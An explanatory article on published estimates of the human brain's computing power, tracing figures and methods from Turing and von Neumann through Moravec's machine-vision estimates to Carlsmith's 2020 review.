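# Estimates of the Human Brain's Computing Power, from von Neumann to the 2020s

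## What the estimates measure and in what units

A brain compute estimate is a published figure for how much computation the human brain performs each second, or how much a machine would need to match or simulate it. The mathematician John von Neumann's early estimate appeared in 1958, and roboticists, nanotechnologists, neuroscientists and forecasters have published many more since. Much of the interest comes from comparing the brain with computers. Given a speed for the brain and a rate at which hardware improves, anyone can work out when a machine of a certain price will match a person's raw computing power. The machine would still need the right software to do what a person does.

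Published estimates of the brain's own computation run from about 10^11 bits per second to 10^28 operations per second, and estimates for a computer simulation that tracks its individual molecules reach 10^43. (10^11 is a one followed by eleven zeros, and each increase of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.) Disagreement about biology explains part of that range. Much of the rest arises because authors counted different things, or used the same name for answers to different questions.

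### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries signals away. At rest, the inside of the cell is at around −70 millivolts relative to the outside. If incoming signals raise it to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly rises sharply, in a pulse called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to its terminals, which release chemicals across a narrow gap onto the next cell. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. The chemicals raise or lower the next neuron's voltage by an amount that modellers summarise in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists think these changes are the main way the brain stores what it learns. Most estimates leave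 out the brain's other signalling routes, including slowly diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts between cells.

The usual figure for the number of neurons in the human brain, 86 billion, comes from a 2009 study by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, which counted cells in the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that four brains can only place the male average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other whole-brain data set he could find, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. He could find no clear source for the older figure of 100 billion, which many brain compute estimates use. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The neuron count is a minor source of uncertainty here because all of these whole-brain totals are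 within a factor of two of each other.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. The textbook range is 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, which implies 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. A synapse is 200 to 500 nanometres across, so seeing one requires an electron microscope, and synapses start to decay shortly after death. Researchers therefore measure the density of synapses in samples and multiply by volume. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, for instance, assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex and calculates its totals from the cortex's volume. Estimates can also differ by a factor of two, because each synapse is shared by two cells. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of the number of neurons and the number of synapses per neuron for this reason, but the usual back-of-envelope calculation does not.

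The firing rate is the number of spikes a neuron sends per second, in hertz (Hz). Some cortical neurons can exceed 300 Hz at their peak, but the average is much lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gathered the evidence on typical rates. Recordings from living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 Hz, and even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. Carlsmith gave most weight to an argument from energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much energy each spike uses and concluded that the cortex has enough for an average of only about 0.16 Hz. Even with assumptions that all tended to underestimate the energy per spike, he got only 0.94 Hz. An average of 1.8 Hz would use more energy than the whole brain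 normally consumes, and 13 Hz more than the whole body. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 Hz.

### A synapse-count estimate worked through

The most common kind of brain compute estimate multiplies these three numbers together. The product is the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second, and the arrival of one spike at one synapse counts as one synaptic operation. With 10^11 neurons, the results in synaptic operations per second are:

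| Synapses per neuron | Average rate of 1 Hz | Average rate of 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^14 | 10^16 |
| 10,000 | 10^15 | 10^17 |

So two people can use the same method with published inputs and get results that differ by a factor of 1,000. The firing rate accounts for most of the difference, while swapping 100 billion neurons for 86 billion would lower every entry by only 14 percent. If Lennie's energy figures are even roughly right, the brain could not sustain anything close to the firing rates in the right-hand column, yet Carlsmith found rates of around 100 Hz in several older estimates. His own range extends lower than the table, since 0.1 Hz with 1,000 synapses per neuron gives 10^13.

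### The units

Computer speed isn't measured in synaptic operations, so authors who want to compare brains with computers have to convert their estimates. Modern authors usually convert to FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers that the machine stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation.

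Estimates differ in how many FLOPs they assign to one synaptic operation. The lowest figure is one, because a spike either arrives or it doesn't, so a program only has to add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Modeling more of the biology takes more FLOPs. In 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed at least 50 per spike, 40 of them to reproduce how the spike's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds and 10 for learning. Carlsmith thought anything from 1 to 100 was defensible. The choice changes all the estimates in the table by up to two orders of magnitude, and no biological measurement has yet settled it.

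Older estimates are often in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a processor's program, which may be arithmetic but may also be fetching a number from memory or comparing two values. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, plotted MIPS against FLOP/s for a range of machines. They found that FLOP/s grew roughly as MIPS to the power 0.8 or 0.9, and that the conversion factor varied by at least two orders of magnitude between machines. A brain estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, becomes 10^14 FLOP/s if each instruction counts as one FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom's working formula gives about 6×10^12 FLOP/s, though this extrapolates well beyond the machines they fitted it to. On graphics chips, FLOP/s can instead exceed instructions per second, because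 one instruction can start many arithmetic operations at once.

Bits cause a different sort of confusion because they can measure either storage or the flow of signals. Storage is given in bits, with no "per second", and doesn't measure speed. Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates of between a quarter of a bit and five bits per synapse, which for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 2.5×10^13 to 5×10^15 bits. Signal flow is given in bits per second, and converting it to operations per second requires an assumption about how many bits one operation handles. If each operation handles one bit, 10^14 bits per second is 10^14 operations per second, but if each handles a 64-bit word, as in a large computer, the same flow is about 1.6×10^12 operations per second.

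Carlsmith reports that Martins and colleagues calculated both kinds of rate for the same brain in 2012, finding 4.3×10^15 spikes per second at synapses, carrying 5.5×10^16 bits per second. That is about 13 bits per spike, so quoting the bit rate as the spike rate overstates it by an order of magnitude. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the bit rate directly after a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, and a reader who mistook bits for operations would conclude that the brain exceeds the top of that range.

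Even when the conversion is sound, FLOP/s doesn't measure memory or how fast data can move around the machine. Carlsmith compares the brain with the V100, a graphics chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. One V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which is inside his range for the brain. But at one byte per synapse, it would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s to hold the brain's synaptic weights in the chips' own memory. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and bandwidth in his FLOP/s estimates.

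### Three questions under one name

"How much computing power does the brain have?" can mean at least three things.

The brain's computing power can mean the amount of computation it performs. This amount is clear for the V100, because its makers designed it around a particular operation and published the speed, but nobody designed the brain around the FLOP. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single answer even for some manufactured chips, such as the MOS 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s, when it runs the video game *Donkey Kong*. One could reproduce what the chip does transistor by transistor, logic gate by logic gate, or by copying only its overall architecture. Each is a correct account of how the 6502 runs the game, and each requires a different number of FLOP/s. A description of the brain can likewise be at the level of proteins, synapses or whole populations of cells.

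An estimate can also measure how much computation would be enough to perform the tasks the brain performs. These tasks are defined by their inputs and outputs, such as reading a scientific paper and returning a competent review of it within a week. A machine may use any method, so the computation it needs may differ from what the brain uses. Someone who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head uses an enormous number of spikes, while a computer needs one FLOP. Carlsmith set out to estimate this quantity. Such an estimate shows that some amount of computation is enough, but not how much less would also be enough. It covers running a finished program, not training it, which takes far more computation. An image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train.

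Other estimates measure how much computation it would take to simulate the brain's biology. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces some of a system's properties, from an emulation, which reproduces all the relevant ones, including the internal steps that lead to the behaviour. Their figures range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that lumps neurons into populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules, depending on which properties are considered relevant. The amount of computation also depends on when the program updates each synapse. A program that updates 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. If it updated a synapse only when a spike arrived, it would make 10^13 to 10^15 updates per second, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the number of spikes that arrive.

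The claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks is therefore compatible with the claim that a detailed electrical simulation needs 10^22. But authors seldom say which question they are answering, and compilers then put the answers in one list. Sandberg and Bostrom's own appendix of earlier figures has "capacity/demands" in its title, which covers both what the brain does and what a computer would need.

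### Four ways to get a number

Carlsmith sorts the estimates by how they were derived. Most use what he calls the mechanistic method, which involves choosing the parts of the brain that seem to do the computing, counting them, and assigning a number of operations to each event. The synapse-count estimate above is the standard example. Researchers who believe that the computing that matters happens in proteins or dendrites count those instead and get much higher figures.

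A functional estimate starts from a program that already does the job of one part of the brain, such as detecting edges and movement as the retina does. It then scales up the computing power that program needs to the whole brain. The scaling factor can be a ratio of weights, volumes, neuron counts or synapse counts, and for the retina the factor ranges from about 1,000 to a million depending on this choice alone.

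The energy-limit estimate uses the brain's power consumption to calculate the most computation that physics would permit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. This is also a ceiling in FLOP/s if every brain process equivalent to a FLOP erases at least one bit.

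To make a communication estimate, a researcher first estimates how much information moves between neurons each second. The researcher then looks at computers whose internal traffic is known and assumes that the brain has about the same ratio of computing power to traffic. Few people have tried this, and the main example is the research group AI Impacts.

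## Turing, von Neumann and the cyberneticists, 1947–1965

The first people to estimate the brain's computing capacity were writing when only a handful of electronic computers existed. They mostly estimated how many components the brain has and how much it can store, because speed did not seem to be the obstacle. The computers' vacuum tubes already switched about a thousand times faster than neurons, but the machines had very little memory. *The Thinking Machine*, a Time article of the period, reported that even engineers who disliked comparisons with the brain agreed that computers needed better memories. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann pointed out that the US Army's ENIAC, an extreme case, weighed 30 tons and used 150 kilowatts to handle 20 ten-digit numbers, or about 700 bits.

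### Turing's storage figures

Alan Turing gave one of the earliest figures in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 (*AMT/B/1* in the Turing Digital Archive). He put the brain's memory at "about ten thousand million binary digits", or 10^10 bits, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Imitation Game*. The ACE, the computer he was then designing, was to store about 200,000 bits, 50,000 times less. The usual estimate of the number of neurons in the brain was also 10^10, which would mean one bit per neuron, though this may be a coincidence.

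In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, without saying whose they were. He leaned toward the lower values. He believed that people use only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher types of thinking, and most of it to retain visual impressions.

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing said he would be surprised if the machine needed more than 10^9 bits of storage (125 megabytes), at any rate against a blind man, who presumably would have no visual memories for it to match. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at about 2×10^9 bits. He offered no measurements to support his estimate and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments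 for his views in general. The Manchester computer he was using had about one six-thousandth of that storage, but he thought 10^7 bits was already practicable.

Turing saw little need for faster machines. The computer parts that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells, and he thought this margin of safety could cover losses of speed elsewhere. He expected the programming to be the hard part. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would produce roughly 10^9 digits, enough to fill the storage he had allowed. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a simpler machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

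In 1950 Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with 10^9 bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, made a bolder prediction in 1965. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity before the century ended.

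### Neurons against vacuum tubes

Von Neumann gave his 1948 lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, to an audience that included neurologists and psychologists. He treated the neuron and the vacuum tube as the same kind of part, a switch that responds to one signal by sending out another, using its own supply of energy. He knew that neurons can respond by degrees to weak stimulation and that much of what happens in the body depends on the chemistry of the blood, but he set both aside to keep the discussion simple.

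Von Neumann put the number of neurons at about 10^10 and thought the exponent was unlikely to be wrong by more than one. A large computer had about 10^4 tubes, so the brain had a million times as many components. A tube in a computer could switch up to a million times per second, while a neuron needed about 1/200 of a second to recover fully. This made the tube 5,000 times faster, which he cut to 2,000 because tubes rarely ran continuously at that rate. But the tube took up about a billion times as much space as a neuron and used a billion times as much energy. He concluded that the tube was about a million times less efficient.

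He traced the difference in size to a single dimension. A tube controlled current in a space about a millimetre deep, and he took the corresponding part of a neuron, its membrane, to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A 1,000-fold difference in length gives a billion-fold difference in volume, which matched his estimate. The match is partly luck, since the membrane is less than 10 nanometres thick, over a hundred times thinner than he supposed.

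Multiplying his component counts by his speeds gives something close to a modern estimate of the brain's computing power. At their maximum rates, 10^10 neurons could send 2×10^12 pulses per second, and 10^4 tubes could switch 10^10 times per second. By this measure the computer was about 200 times behind the brain, compared with a million times by component count. Turing's thousandfold margin of safety therefore disappears once the number of components is included, and his argument works only if he was right that most of the brain is irrelevant to the imitation game.

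Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist at the University of Illinois, also spoke at the symposium. He was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and Time reported his view that the brain actually is a computer. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, he reasoned that 10 million tubes could match the brain's 10 billion neurons because tubes work a thousand times faster. But he thought such a machine would need the whole output of Niagara Falls for power and the river's water for cooling. He exaggerated the power needed, since at ENIAC's 7.5 watts per tube, 10 million tubes would need 75 megawatts, a small part of what the falls can generate. One tube for every neuron would need 75 gigawatts, far more than the falls could supply.

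McCulloch also calculated how much information passes through a person. Each eye has about 100 million light receptors, each of which can fire or not fire in any millisecond, so an eye could take in up to 10^11 bits per second. With the logician Walter Pitts, he calculated that an impossibly good pianist, who could strike keys with every finger ten times a second at any of ten strengths, would produce only about 2,000 bits per second. The rate therefore falls by a factor of about 100 million between the eyes and the hands. McCulloch attributed part of the loss to the way neurons achieve reliability. A neuron that fires only when several signals arrive together ignores most random ones, but it also discards information. Estimates of the brain's speed in bits per second therefore depend on where in the nervous system the bits are counted.

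### Von Neumann's book

Early in 1955 Yale University invited von Neumann to give a series of lectures on the computer and the brain. He developed bone cancer that summer and was still working on the manuscript when he entered hospital in April 1956. He died in February 1957 without finishing it, as his widow Klara recounts in her preface (reprinted in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*). Yale published the unfinished manuscript in 1958.

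The comparison of components in von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, includes transistors, which had begun to replace tubes:

| | 1948 lecture | 1958 book |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 10^10 | 10^10 or somewhat more |
| Active components in a large computer | about 10^4 | 3,000 to 30,000 |
| How much faster the artificial component is | 2,000 to 5,000 times | 10^4 to 10^5 times |
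| How much less space and energy the neuron uses | about 10^9 times | 10^8 to 10^9 times |
| The neuron's overall advantage for its size | about 10^6 times | about 10^4 times |

The neuron's advantage fell by a factor of about 100 in under a decade, mostly because machines improved. But a factor of about three came from von Neumann raising his estimate of the neuron's recovery time from 0.005 to about 0.015 seconds.

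Von Neumann was wary of the last row because dividing the advantage in size by the disadvantage in speed assumes that a few fast components can always replace many slow ones, and the reverse. The same objection applies to McCulloch's 10 million tubes. Some operations need the results of earlier ones, so many slow components can't do them all at once. A machine that does operations one after another has to store its intermediate results, so a tube replacing a thousand neurons would need a memory for the state of all of them.

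### A lifetime of impressions

The book's best-known figures come from a short passage about memory. Nobody knew where the brain keeps its memories, and von Neumann compared this ignorance to that of the Greeks, who suspected that the mind was in the diaphragm. One possibility was that groups of neurons store information by passing signals around in loops, but he had already told McCulloch at the symposium that a nervous system built this way would probably need more neurons than there are. So he estimated the memory's capacity from the amount of information the nervous system takes in.

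A standard receptor, he wrote, seems to accept about 14 distinct impressions per second, and he counted each as one bit. He assumed that all 10^10 nerve cells act as receptors, for signals from either outside or inside the body. He also assumed that the brain never truly erases anything, and that a life lasts 60 years, or about 2×10^9 seconds. The calculation is then:

- 14 bits per second × 10^10 cells = 1.4×10^11 bits per second
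- 1.4×10^11 bits per second × 2×10^9 seconds = 2.8×10^20 bits

Only the second result answers his question. The first measures how fast information enters, not how many operations the brain performs, although later compilers have listed it among estimates of the brain's computation.

Von Neumann's rate overstates what the senses take in because it assumes that every cell is a receptor. Most neurons receive their signals from other neurons, so adding up all their inputs counts the same information many times. By McCulloch's figures, the two eyes have 200 million light receptors. At 14 bits per second each, they would take in 2.8×10^9 bits per second, a fiftieth of von Neumann's total. McCulloch also thought that the eye passes on only about a hundredth of what it receives, which would leave 2.8×10^7 bits per second. The other senses would add to this.

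Von Neumann gives no source in the book for the figure of 14 impressions per second, and it is hard to reconcile with his other numbers. His recovery time of 0.015 seconds would allow 67 responses per second. He also wrote that nerves signalling the strength of a stimulus usually carry 50 to 200 pulses per second, which would raise the total to between 5×10^11 and 2×10^12. Modern evidence on energy use instead suggests average rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, at which 10^10 neurons would send only 10^9 to 10^10 spikes per second.

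The lifetime total depends even more on the assumption that nothing is forgotten. Von Neumann wrote that some evidence supported this but didn't describe it. If memories are stored in synapses, as many neuroscientists now think, each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would have to hold between 280,000 and 2.8 million bits. The estimates Sandberg and Bostrom collected in 2008 range from a quarter of a bit to five bits per synapse. Von Neumann's total is also far above Turing's highest figure of 10^15 bits and the 10^16 that von Neumann quoted in 1949.

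Von Neumann compared his estimate of the brain's memory, 2.8×10^20 bits, with the memory of computers and thought it reasonable. He argued that the ratio of the brain's memory to a computer's was not unreasonably larger than the ratio of their active components. His own numbers don't support this. The brain had about 10^6 times as many active components as a large computer, but roughly 10^14 to 10^15 times as much memory, since such a computer could store 10^5 to 10^6 bits.

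The rate of 1.4×10^11 is more useful as a measure of traffic inside the brain, with each of the 10^10 neurons sending 14 pulses per second. Elsewhere in the book, von Neumann suggested that the components to count might be synapses, because a cell that responds to some combinations of synapses and not to others does more than a single switch can. He thought this might raise the number of components by a factor of 10 to 100, which would raise his rate to about 10^12 to 10^13 per second. With the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron that textbooks now give, the rate becomes 1.4×10^14 to 1.4×10^15 synaptic operations per second, well within the range of modern synapse-count estimates. Most of the gap between von Neumann's original rate and later ones comes from his not counting synapses.

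### Precision

Von Neumann thought the brain also differs from a computer in precision. Computers of his time handled numbers to 10 or 12 decimal digits, even when the user wanted only a rough answer, because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. In 1948 he gave the example of a problem with 100 million multiplications. If the rounding errors are random, they add up to about 10,000 times one error (the square root of 100 million). To get a result accurate to one part in ten, each step must be accurate to one part in 100,000, or five decimal digits. In practice a machine would need eight to ten digits, because later steps often magnify early errors.

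Nerves are far from this precise. They signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they send pulses, and at 50 to 200 pulses per second von Neumann thought this allowed only two or three decimal digits. The method is reliable, however, because losing one pulse barely changes the frequency, whereas losing one digit can turn a number into nonsense. He inferred that the brain can't do long chains of arithmetic, since the errors would make the result useless, and must reach its answers in far fewer successive steps. The retina, for example, substantially reorganises an image using only three synapses in a row.

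When the psychologist Karl Lashley objected at the symposium that accuracy is never found in living things, von Neumann replied that the brain might still need high precision internally, and that a system of digits was the only known technique that even remotely resembled whatever the brain used. By the time he wrote the book, he had changed his mind and concluded that the brain's notation is statistical. In his 2012 foreword, Ray Kurzweil credits von Neumann with defining an "essential equivalence" between brain and computer, but von Neumann ends the book by arguing that the brain's internal language must differ considerably from mathematics as people write it.

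Precision also affects how much arithmetic a neural event represents. Von Neumann calculated in 1948 that multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about 1,000 elementary steps, because each number has about 30 binary digits and the machine must multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other. Three-digit numbers have about 10 binary digits each, so multiplying them takes only about 100 steps. By this count, treating each synaptic event as a ten-digit multiplication credits the brain with ten times as many elementary steps as its precision warrants.

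### Bremermann's physical limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system, including any brain or computer, can process more than 2×10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, however it works. He used "process" to mean sending bits through channels within the system.

Bremermann's argument starts from the fact that information needs a physical form, such as a set of distinguishable energy levels. A system of mass m has at most mc² of energy for this, where c is the speed of light. If the levels are ΔE apart, that energy can represent at most mc²/ΔE bits at once. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, reading levels that close together takes at least h/ΔE seconds, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the number of bits by the time cancels ΔE and leaves mc²/h bits per second. For one gram this is about 1.4×10^47, which he rounded up.

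A 1.4-kilogram brain could therefore process up to about 3×10^50 bits per second, some 39 orders of magnitude more than von Neumann's rate. This is of little use as a limit on the brain. Landauer's principle gives a far lower ceiling, about 7×10^21 bits erased per second, because that calculation uses the 20 watts the brain runs on rather than all the energy contained in its mass.

Some of the people Bremermann showed the limit to found it too imprecise. He replied that it was valuable because it was universal, and he used it to argue that faster hardware alone would never solve certain problems. Chess, for example, has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, but a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit for ten billion years, would process about 4×10^92 bits. He concluded that progress on such problems would have to come from better search methods.

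## Moravec's estimates from machine vision, 1976–1998

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture. Moravec came to believe that AI researchers were struggling mainly because their computers were too slow, and he tried to work out by how much. Von Neumann had compared neurons with vacuum tubes, but Moravec had programs that did roughly what some groups of neurons do, so he could base his estimate of the brain's computing power on how much computing those programs used.

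Moravec wrote up the argument in May 1976 as *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* and revised it in 1978 as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. AI laboratories usually used the PDP-10, which cost about half a million dollars new and ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). He concluded that such machines were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match people at tasks like seeing.

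### The visual system against a PDP-10

Moravec treated vision as a series of simple operations on an image, such as subtracting the local average from each point to bring out the edges. The retina does a few of these, and he assumed that the visual cortex does as much computing for its size as the retina. He then reasoned as follows:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so each image has about a million points, or pixels.
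- The visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so it performs about 1,000 operations on each image.
- The eye handles about ten images per second.

Moravec estimated that matching human vision would take 10,000 operations per second, each on a million-pixel image. A tightly written PDP-10 program took at least 10 seconds to do one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million pixels is about 16 times as many, so one operation would take about 160 seconds. The PDP-10 was therefore too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

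The figure of 1,000 operations is the weakest part of this estimate. The human cortex is a few millimetres thick, so a thousandth of its thickness is a few micrometres, less than the width of a typical neuron's cell body. The measurement of the program has held up better, since 160 seconds at a million instructions per second comes to 160 instructions per pixel, and Moravec was still using about 100 in 1998.

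### Counting possible states

For his second estimate, Moravec wanted a measure that would apply to any device. He reasoned that a rock does no computing because anyone can predict what it will do next, so a device's computing power should depend on how many different things it could do next. If a device can move to any of N equally likely states in time t, its "compute power" is (log2 N) / t bits per second.

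Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and that each can change once per millisecond. (Elsewhere in the same essay he gave animals of near-human intelligence 100 billion.) The brain then has 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states, and specifying one of them takes 4×10^10 bits per millisecond, or 4×10^13 bits per second.

A PDP-10 instruction took about a microsecond and combined one of 2^5 commands with one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. But many sequences of instructions differ only in order and give the same result, so Moravec corrected for this and got 8.5 million bits per second. The figure for the brain is 4.7 million times larger, which he described as about a million times.

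In comparing the brain with a computer, Moravec counted everything the neurons could do under any wiring, but only what the computer's programs could do with its existing wiring. He pointed out that the parts of a PDP-10, perhaps 100,000 devices that each switch in 100 nanoseconds, could reach 10^12 bits per second if engineers rewired them for each task. By that measure, the brain would be only 40 times faster.

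The calculation also assumes that a neuron has a 50% chance of firing in any given millisecond, which means an average of 500 spikes per second. At 1 spike per second, close to the maximum that the energy evidence allows, Moravec's formula for unequal probabilities gives about 11 bits per second per neuron instead of 1,000. The total falls to about 5×10^11 bits per second, about 50,000 times the figure for the PDP-10.

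In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Moravec argued that his two results agreed. A gap of 100,000 for vision implies a gap of a million for the whole brain, since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain. But the results agree this closely only because he had already reduced the vision figure by a factor of 16, without a measurement to support the reduction.

### The ten-year forecast and McCarthy's reply

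The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected the new market for microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. In 1976 about $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. The thousandfold fall he expected would reduce this to a million dollars by about 1986, instead of 1991 at the earlier rate. If software kept pace, he wrote, machines that think as well as people might appear within ten years, and after another fifteen they would cost as little as a pocket calculator.

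He soon became more cautious. In *The Endless Frontier* he expected a $10 million computer with enough power by the start of the 21st century. He also compared technology with evolution. Evolution had taken about 300 million years for each of three steps, from the first neurons to worms, from worms to simple vertebrates, and from simple vertebrates to people. Technology had produced electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, he thought, semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so he expected truly smart machines by 2010.

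Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy was not sure that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec wanted. He also thought existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. Both points imply that AI mainly lacked ideas. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

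McCarthy also disputed Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the speed to run them. He called it "simply false" and argued from Moravec's own figures. If human vision takes 1,000 operations per image and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, the machine should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a newer model, would take about nine hours. Anyone who knew the right operations could therefore have demonstrated human-level vision on a single picture.

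This is a good objection, because a slow computer can still run a correct program, but Moravec's essay contains a partial answer. He could often judge a change to his program only after it had processed tens of pictures, which took hours, and many of the improvements he wanted to try would have slowed it by another factor of 10 or 100. Nobody could find the right 1,000 operations by trial and error at two days per picture. Faster machines would help people discover the programs as well as run them. But if so, nobody can predict how long the discovery will take from the brain's speed.

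### The retina in *Mind Children*

By the mid-1980s Moravec was working on a book, *Mind Children* (1988), and decided to redo the calculation more carefully. This time he started from the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system. He repeated the argument in *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book.

In the retina, layers of cells compare and average the signals from the light receptors. About a million ganglion cells then send the results to the brain along the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one patch of the image about ten times per second, for example on whether it contains an edge or something moving. Vision programs did similar work on television pictures, and they needed at least 100 instructions for each result. To match the retina, a computer would therefore need:

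- 1 million results × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec's estimate for the retina, 10^9 instructions per second, was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer at the time. He multiplied it by 10,000 to get 10^13 instructions per second for the whole brain. He chose this factor as a compromise between the brain's neuron count, about 1,000 times the retina's, and its volume, which he put at 100,000 times the retina's. The volume ratio is larger because retinal neurons are smaller than average.

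Moravec's 1988 book put the total at ten trillion operations per second, or 10^13, and he cited that figure in *The Universal Robot* (1991). Some later reviews give it as 10^14. The reviewers may have confused units. *Building a brain, revisited* (Nagle 1990), a January post to an online discussion group, cited the book for 10^14 bits per second. Reviewers may also have mixed up the book's figure with Moravec's next estimate, which was 10^14.

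The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. Moravec expected that if this continued, a supercomputer would reach 10^13 instructions per second in a little over twenty years and a personal computer would in forty, around 2030.

### 100 million MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, kept the figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina but dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave a total of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. The change in scaling accounted for the entire tenfold increase over his 1988 estimate. He published the same calculation that year in a book chapter, *Brains, Eyes and Computers*.

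In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled scaling by neuron count in *Mind Children* and then switching to volume. His memory was slightly wrong, since scaling by neuron count alone would have given 10^12.

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. He was instead estimating the computing power that efficient programs would need to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together.

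Moravec found some support for his estimate of 100 million MIPS in the brain's memory. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is also the usual ratio in computers. But he noted that people had built computers with this ratio to suit human users, and that machines for other purposes have very different ratios. The match is therefore weak evidence about the brain's speed.

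### From the retina to the brain

Each total in this table starts from 1,000 MIPS for the retina, and only the scaling factor differs:

| How much larger the brain is than the retina | Factor | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| By number of neurons | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Moravec's compromise of 1988 | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| By volume, as Moravec stated it in 1998 | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| By volume, for a retina of 1 cm² | 30,000 | 3×10^13 |
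| By volume, for a retina of 11 cm² | 2,700 | 2.7×10^12 |

The last two rows are a check on Moravec's ratio of volumes. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness is 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a 1,500 cubic centimetre brain is 30,000 times as large. A factor of 100,000 would require a retina of only 0.3 square centimetres. An adult human retina actually covers about 11 square centimetres, which lowers the factor to about 2,700, or about 5,500 if the retina is only a quarter of a millimetre thick. With the larger area, scaling by volume and by neuron count give much closer results, both well below 10^14.

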